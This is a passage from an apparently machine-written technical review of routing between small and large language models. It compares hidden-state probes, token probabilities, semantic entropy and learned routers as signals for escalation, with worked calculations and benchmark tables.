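Suppose the large model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the small model answers B. The two models disagree with probability 0.9, and two answers sampled from the large model differ with probability 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of 0.72. On another question, the large model gives five different answers equally often and the small model gives a sixth. The two models always disagree, but two answers from the large model differ 80% of the time, so the score is 0.2. The score therefore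 ranks the first question higher, where escalation is more useful, while raw disagreement would rank the second higher.

The researchers sampled several answers from both models during training and fitted a separate probe to each kind of disagreement. Once trained, these probes need only the small model's hidden states. The researchers trained the correctness probe on the true answers instead. The table shows accuracy when the small model answers once and 20% of questions are escalated.

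| Benchmark | Small model alone | Correctness probe | Raw disagreement | Corrected disagreement | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | 38.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Spider (database queries) | 49.9% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| AceCode (programming) | 44.7% | 50.1% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

On maths, the corrected score beat the correctness probe by five points, and nearly all of that gain came from subtracting the large model's disagreement with itself. On database queries, the choice of label made little difference.

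The method is most attractive when an agent takes many steps and each step is hard to check. In WebShop, a simulated online store, a stronger model took over individual actions. With about 40% of actions escalated, the agent completed 46% of tasks when corrected disagreement selected the actions, 26% with raw disagreement, 20% with random choice and 15% with token entropy.

The weak point is that the score treats the large model's answers as correct. If the large model always gives the same wrong answer to a question that the small model gets right, the score reaches its maximum of 1, and escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

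### Stopping in the middle of an answer

Shaikh treats escalation as a decision that the system can make after any token. It starts from the small model's average success rate, say 60%, and converts it to log-odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Each new token brings evidence e, such as its entropy, and the system adds

λ(e) = ln(f₁(e) / f₀(e)),

where f₁ and f₀ are how often that evidence appears in answers that turn out right and wrong. If three tokens in a row each have an entropy that is twice as common in wrong answers, the log-odds fall by 3 × 0.69 to −1.67, which is a 16% chance of success.

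If the only alternative to escalating now is to finish the answer, the system should escalate when this chance is below

q − L/W + (cost of the remaining tokens)/W.

At the last token, this formula is the same as the ordinary escalation rule. In the earlier example with q = 0.8 and W = 4L, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.60 if the remaining tokens would cost 0.2L. But the formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, and in Shaikh's simulation it escalated 62% of questions at the first token. The best policy kept the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 during the answer and raised it to 0.75 at the end.

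In the test on real models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B attempted 257 programming tasks and could escalate to the 7B version. In this simpler setup, a logistic regression on running averages of three token-level signals replaced the step-by-step update, and the threshold stayed constant. The system escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%. A system that waited for complete answers generated over 40% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy.

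Shaikh reports the compute as 0.98 times what the small model uses alone, but counts tokens from both models equally. The large model has nearly five times as many parameters, so the actual compute was well above the small model's. Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence, because the AUROC was 0.51 at the start of an answer and reached 0.76 only at the end.

### Why a probe can work where the prompt fails

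A learned router is trained on outcomes, which for the Capability Head were the judged results of the small model's own attempts at 120,000 examples. A prompted model is only told to hold back if unsure, and has no record of when it was wrong before. Wu and colleagues' results show how much this can matter for ranking, since self-evaluation was no better than guessing for the same Llama model whose hidden states gave ProbeDirichlet an AUROC of 0.69.

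The threshold is also set outside the model. The small model always answers and the routing code compares the score with 0.8, so Qwen3.5-9B's tendency to defer too rarely in the self-switching test does not affect routing.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues describe their method as giving models a form of self-awareness, which goes further than their evidence. A probe can predict a model's errors without the model being self-aware, because it may detect the topic of a question, its length or its similarity to earlier failures. The training experiments support this reading. If the hidden states contained one general signal for "this answer is wrong", a probe trained on maths and everyday requests should have found it on academic subjects too.

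Some of what the probes detect does not depend on the form of the question. A probe that He and colleagues trained on typed questions had an AUROC of 0.855 on the same questions spoken aloud. The probe therefore doesn't depend on typed input, but it could still be tracking how hard the subject is.

A probe can't show that a small model conceals its errors, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model never receives its score. Researchers would need evidence that the model uses the information about errors in its hidden states when it writes an answer, and then withholds it. The error signal can also be weak, as it was for the probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma 3 27B.

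## Does the learned router's advantage hold in a fair comparison?

The learned router outscored prompted self-abstention in the self-switching test, but it also escalated many more questions. Random routing can match the router's escalation rate without using any information about the questions, so comparing the two shows how much of the router's gain came from escalating more questions and how much came from choosing them well.

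### Random escalation at the router's rate

If a share r of the questions goes to the large model by chance, the expected score is

small model's score + r × (large model's score − small model's score).

Ghasemabadi and colleagues report that the router spent $4.57 of a possible $7.59 on ScreenSpot-Pro, so r is about 0.60 and the expected score is 0.47 + 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.58. On MMLU-Pro, the router spent $2.30 of a possible $5.85, so r is about 0.39 and the expected score is 0.71 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.745.

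| | ScreenSpot-Pro | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Prompted self-abstention | 0.472 | 0.703 |
| Random routing at the router's rate (calculated) | 0.58 | 0.745 |
| Learned router | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Large model alone | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The router scored 17 points higher than the small model on ScreenSpot-Pro. About 11 of those points came from escalating more, and the other six from choosing better what to escalate. On MMLU-Pro, its seven-point gain split evenly between the two. Random routing would also have beaten the prompted system, by 11 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 4 on MMLU-Pro. The large gap between the router and the prompted system is therefore mostly evidence that the prompted model deferred too rarely.

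The router's choices helped for this pair of models and for others. By the same calculation, the router beats random routing on MMLU-Pro by 1.7 to 4.5 points for all seven pairs that Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested, and on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3 to 6 points for all five pairs with a result. Noise could explain one of these leads but probably not all twelve, even though the results aren't fully independent, because the pairs share questions and large models.

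The share of cost only approximates the escalation rate, because the large model may write more on some questions than on others. Ghasemabadi and colleagues report both costs and calls for AndroidWorld, the phone benchmark, which makes a rough check possible. With one pair of models, the routed system cost 9.3% as much as the large model alone and made 8.3% as many large-model calls. With the other pair, it cost 14% as much and made 16% as many large-model calls. If the true escalation rates on the two main benchmarks were a fifth higher or lower than the cost shares, the router would lead random routing by 4 to 8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and about 3 to 4 points on MMLU-Pro.

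### Other checks on an escalation signal

Ramin Pishehvar and colleagues at Cisco recommend this random baseline and several other checks in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. They developed these checks after withdrawing a promising result of their own on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

Researchers should first specify whether the signal is supposed to predict that the small model is wrong, that the large model is right, or both. Escalating corrects an error only when both are true. Pishehvar and colleagues tried all three on 250 maths problems from GSM8K, with Gemma 3 1B as the small model and Gemma 3 12B as the large one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for the small model's errors, but only 0.734 for whether escalation would correct an error and 0.639 for the large model's failures.

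The drop from 0.871 to 0.734 occurs because the small model's answers can be just as inconsistent on a problem that the large model can solve as on one that neither model can solve. The small model got 62.8% of the problems wrong, and the large model got only about a third of those right. The Capability Head's AUROCs also measure only how well it predicts the small model's success, so they may likewise overstate how well it finds the questions worth escalating.

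On GSM8K, semantic entropy easily beat random routing. With 56% of the problems escalated, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random routing and 48.4% for the large model alone. About nine of the 16 points gained over the small model came from choosing which problems to escalate. The system beat the large model because the small model kept some problems that only it got right.

A fair comparison should also check whether a crude measure of difficulty does as well. The withdrawn result came from a set of artificial arithmetic questions. Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers to each question, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A rule that multiplied the number of digits in the question by the number of operations did about as well, scoring 0.839 and 0.830 without sampling any answers.

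GSM8K has no such shortcut. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649. A router couldn't use this measure anyway, because it wouldn't have the solution. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.22 higher, so it captured more than difficulty on these problems.

A perfect router would be right whenever either model is right. On the arithmetic questions it would score 67.7%, only 2.1 points above the large model, so no signal could have improved much on always using the large model. On GSM8K it would score 57.2%, almost nine points above the large model.

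This check matters less to an operator who wants to save money, because routing can cut costs substantially even on a benchmark where it can't raise accuracy. The small model got 37 of the 96 arithmetic questions right, so a perfect router could have avoided more than a third of the large-model calls with no loss of accuracy.

Compute is also semantic entropy's weakest point. Pishehvar and colleagues count an answer from the small model as one unit of compute and an answer from the large model as 12, based on their parameter counts. Sampling ten answers and escalating 56% of the problems takes 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, while using the large model alone takes 12. With five samples, the AUROC was almost unchanged and the system reached 52.0% accuracy using 11.6 units, only 3% fewer than the large model alone. A probe or a token probability needs just one answer, so escalating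 56% of the problems would take 1 + 0.56 × 12 = 7.7 units.

Pishehvar and colleagues also describe a hidden-state probe trained to predict whether escalation would correct an error. They used Gemma 3 270M as the small model and Gemma 3 4B as the large one. A series of changes raised the AUROC from 0.733 for semantic entropy to 0.895, and adding the probe was the most important of these changes.

That improvement is weak evidence for probes because the test set had only 26 questions. Accuracy after routing rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, which is one more correct answer. The researchers also appear to have used these questions to decide which changes to keep, which would inflate the final score. The questions were again artificial arithmetic, and the researchers reported no difficulty baseline for the probe, so the probe may only have learned to count digits.

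### Token probabilities against trained routers

A trained router also has to beat scores that need no training. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared the two for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The untrained score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The trained router was a logistic regression on the question's embedding, a vector that represents its text. Nguyen fitted the router to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, labelled by whether the small model had answered them correctly, then tested both methods on other MMLU-Pro questions and on 500 TriviaQA questions.

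| AUROC | Token probability, MMLU-Pro | Trained router, MMLU-Pro | Token probability, TriviaQA | Trained router, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On the benchmark used for training, only the difference for Qwen is larger than the noise. More training examples would probably not have helped the router, because its scores levelled off after 250 to 500 examples. On TriviaQA, the router was close to guessing, while the token probabilities worked better than they had on the training benchmark.

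The MMLU-Pro scores depend heavily on a language-model judge, which graded between 74% and 97% of the responses because the models often failed to give their answers in the expected format. When Nguyen had a second judge regrade 100 of those responses, the two judges disagreed on 13%.

This result counts against routers that read only the question. Nguyen didn't test hidden-state probes, but the experiment may make some probe results less impressive. Wu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.69 for their probe on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 to 0.52 for three scores based on output probabilities. For the same model, Nguyen got 0.65 and 0.80 with a score averaged over the whole answer. The benchmarks differ, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods, but a better baseline might well have reduced the probe's lead.

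Token probabilities performed better in this comparison, but they still aren't a good guide to escalation. Averaged over Nguyen's three models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 35.8% for the small model and 78.7% for the large one. Escalating the 40% of questions with the lowest token probabilities raised accuracy to 55.8%. Escalating a random 40% would have raised it to 35.8 + 0.4 × 42.9 = 53.0%, so ranking questions by token probability accounted for less than three of the 20 points gained.

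### A probe against sequence likelihood and Self-REF

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, ran a comparison that does include hidden-state probes. Their system runs entirely on local hardware and passes the questions it can't handle to a person. One version uses only Qwen3.5-4B, which answers directly, then reasons at length if a probe on the finished answer predicts that the answer is wrong. If the probe also predicts that the final answer is wrong, the system passes the question to the person.

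The researchers compared deferral signals by withholding the 10% of answers that each signal ranked lowest among those this system would deliver. The alternatives included sequence likelihood, which is based on the probability of the generated text, and the confidence token from Self-REF. The results below are for BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles on which the system gets 11.3% of all questions wrong if it never defers.

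| How the 10% were chosen | Wrong answers delivered, per 100 questions | Errors among the 10 deferred |
|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Self-REF | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Sequence likelihood | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Probe | 4.9 | 6.4 |

At the same deferral rate, the probe caught nearly twice as many errors as either alternative. It also left the fewest wrong answers in four of the five other comparisons, which covered two sets of medical exam questions and a version of the system with four model sizes. In the remaining comparison, it trailed sequence likelihood by about one point.

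The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. First, Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned the small model so that its hidden states would predict correctness, which Ghasemabadi and colleagues did not do. When Qwen3.5-4B answered BBH questions directly, this fine-tuning raised the probe's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.91. Alkiek and colleagues don't report how many errors a probe on the unmodified model would have caught at 10% deferral, so it is unclear whether that probe would have beaten sequence likelihood. Second, Self-REF was applied to answers from a different model, although it trains a model to judge its own answers.

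The comparison of whole systems needs a stronger baseline. In the version with four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, HARISSA was 12 points more accurate on MedQA than a cascade based on Self-REF, with about the same average wait. But using the 4B model for every question would have been faster than that cascade and nine points more accurate. The Self-REF cascade always starts with the 2B model, which gets fewer than half of the MedQA questions right, and the cascade accepted that model's answer 43% of the time.

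An operator could also pick between two sizes at random, in proportions that give the same average wait as HARISSA:

| Benchmark | HARISSA | Self-REF cascade | 4B model alone | Random mix with HARISSA's wait (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81.8% in 11.6 s | 69.7% in 11.4 s | 78.8% in 9.8 s | 79.7% |
| MedMCQA | 60.2% in 7.1 s | 59.7% in 9.0 s | 63.1% in 7.8 s | 60.1% |
| BBH | 91.3% in 8.1 s | 71.9% in 7.3 s | 82.8% in 5.7 s | 85.5% |

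HARISSA beats the random mix by about six points on BBH and two on MedQA, but has no lead on MedMCQA. Its probes improved the choice of model on two of the three benchmarks, but by much less than the comparison with Self-REF suggests.

### What a probe adds to the text of the question

If a probe only recognises types of question that the small model usually gets wrong, a classifier that reads the question text could replace it. Several groups have measured how much the hidden states add beyond the text.

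Alkiek and colleagues trained a text classifier to predict whether Qwen3.5-4B would answer each question correctly, and compared it with probes on the model before and after fine-tuning. These are the AUROCs when the model answers directly:

| Benchmark | Text classifier | Probe before the answer, original model | Probe after the answer, original model | Probe after the answer, fine-tuned model |
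|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedMCQA | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| BBH | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

In the original model, a classifier using the hidden states before the answer was only 0.02 to 0.05 better than one using the text. After the answer, the advantage grew to 0.18 on MedQA but was only 0.04 on BBH. BBH mixes sixteen kinds of puzzle, so a classifier can do well by telling them apart. MedQA questions look much alike, and it is hard to guess from their wording whether the model knows a particular fact. These results favour designs that read the finished answer, as the Capability Head does.

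Wu and colleagues found a somewhat larger advantage for a probe used before the model answered. The probe's AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of a classifier trained on question embeddings, on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks.

How much the hidden states add also depends on the small model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei compared probes with four baselines that use only features of the question, such as its words, its length and any year it mentions. On his own factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, which is within the noise. That baseline was unusually strong because it also used Kazei's labels for whether each question was well known, obscure or too recent for the model, which a real router wouldn't have.

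Kazei then used PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and drew samples in which the model was right exactly half the time. The probe beat the best baseline by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.2 3B is smaller than Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects differences in later training, such as Llama's training on refusals. A probe that works on one small model therefore may not work on another of similar size.

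A classifier can also use the text of the finished answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of classifier with a hidden-state probe on hard maths problems, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. The probe used hidden states from the whole chain of reasoning to predict whether the final answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. The text classifier used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, and scored 0.78 and 0.77.

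The probe's lead was larger than chance would explain but smaller than 0.05, the margin the researchers had set in advance for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, so the hidden states held some information that the text features lacked. The researchers also found that they had recorded the last hidden state too early for about half of the responses, which may have made the probe less accurate.

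Subhnil and colleagues then looked at which errors the probe missed. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B model's probe missed 47% of the failures in which the model could still have succeeded right up to the end, and about 80% of those in which the model had almost no chance from the start.

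This ranking is the wrong way round for escalation, because another attempt by the small model might fix a recoverable failure, while a failure in which one step ruined the attempt needs a stronger model. Raising the cutoff would catch more of both, but it would also escalate more right answers. The probe's training seems to affect the ranking, because another probe, trained partly on how often the restarted attempts succeeded, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

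### New tasks

Nguyen's text-based router failed when the questions changed from MMLU-Pro to TriviaQA. Probes on hidden states can fail the same way. Kazei trained probes on one set of factual questions and applied them to another without refitting. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. All three sets contained short factual questions, so this was a fairly mild test.

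The Capability Head's results on ScreenSpot-Pro don't show that it can handle a new kind of task, because it was trained on three datasets of similar tasks, in which a model has to find or operate parts of an interface. It was also trained on TriviaQA, the benchmark used to test its decisions about when to search the web. A head trained only on visual maths did much worse on ScreenSpot-Pro, so an operator with an unusual task, such as classifying insurance claims, will probably need to add examples of that task to the training data.

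Sometimes even retraining on the new task isn't enough. Pishehvar and colleagues built a router that finds similar past questions and predicts that the large model will do as well as it did on those. Its AUROC was 0.908 on the arithmetic questions but 0.518 on GSM8K, even though they had rebuilt the collection of past questions from GSM8K problems.

They had predicted this collapse with a test that an operator could repeat. They estimated each stored question's difficulty from that of its closest neighbours. These estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true difficulty for arithmetic but only 0.23 for GSM8K, where similarly worded problems can need very different amounts of work.

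Token probabilities avoid part of this problem because they don't need fitting to a particular set of questions. Their quality still varies between tasks, and on the artificial arithmetic their AUROC for predicting the small model's errors was 0.43, worse than guessing. Pishehvar and colleagues suspect that harder sums led to longer working, full of predictable filler words that raised the average probability. An operator needs labelled examples from a new task to find out whether either kind of score works there.

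### What a trained router costs to build

A probe needs the small model's weights, or at least software that exposes its hidden states. Operators can therefore use one with an open-weight model on their own hardware, but not with a small model that a company sells only as an online service.

A probe also needs graded answers from the small model. Alkiek and colleagues used about 10,000 training questions for each medical benchmark and about 2,200 for BBH. In the version with four model sizes, each model had to answer every question. The Capability Head needed 120,000 examples, whereas a few hundred can be enough to set a threshold on token probabilities.

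A new small model needs a newly trained probe, because its hidden states have different dimensions and meanings. Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four model sizes separately. Nguyen's text-based router was easier to reuse. When trained on Qwen's successes and failures, it predicted those of Llama and Mistral about as well as routers trained on those models did. This worked because the router had learned which questions are hard for models in general, but that also limits how well it can judge any particular model.

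These costs are modest for a busy system. Nguyen spent about $25 and two hours per model training the text-based router. Training a Capability Head fits in 16 GB of GPU memory and took less than a day, including data preparation. On ScreenSpot-Pro, routing saved $3.02 over 1,581 items compared with using the large model throughout, or about 0.19 cents per item. At that rate, if the Capability Head's GPU time cost $50, the router would pay for itself after about 26,000 items.

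Now suppose the operator could have used token probabilities instead, and the probe matches their accuracy while escalating five percentage points fewer items. A large-model call on ScreenSpot-Pro costs about half a cent, so the probe saves 0.024 cents per item. The operator would need about 200,000 items to recover the $50.
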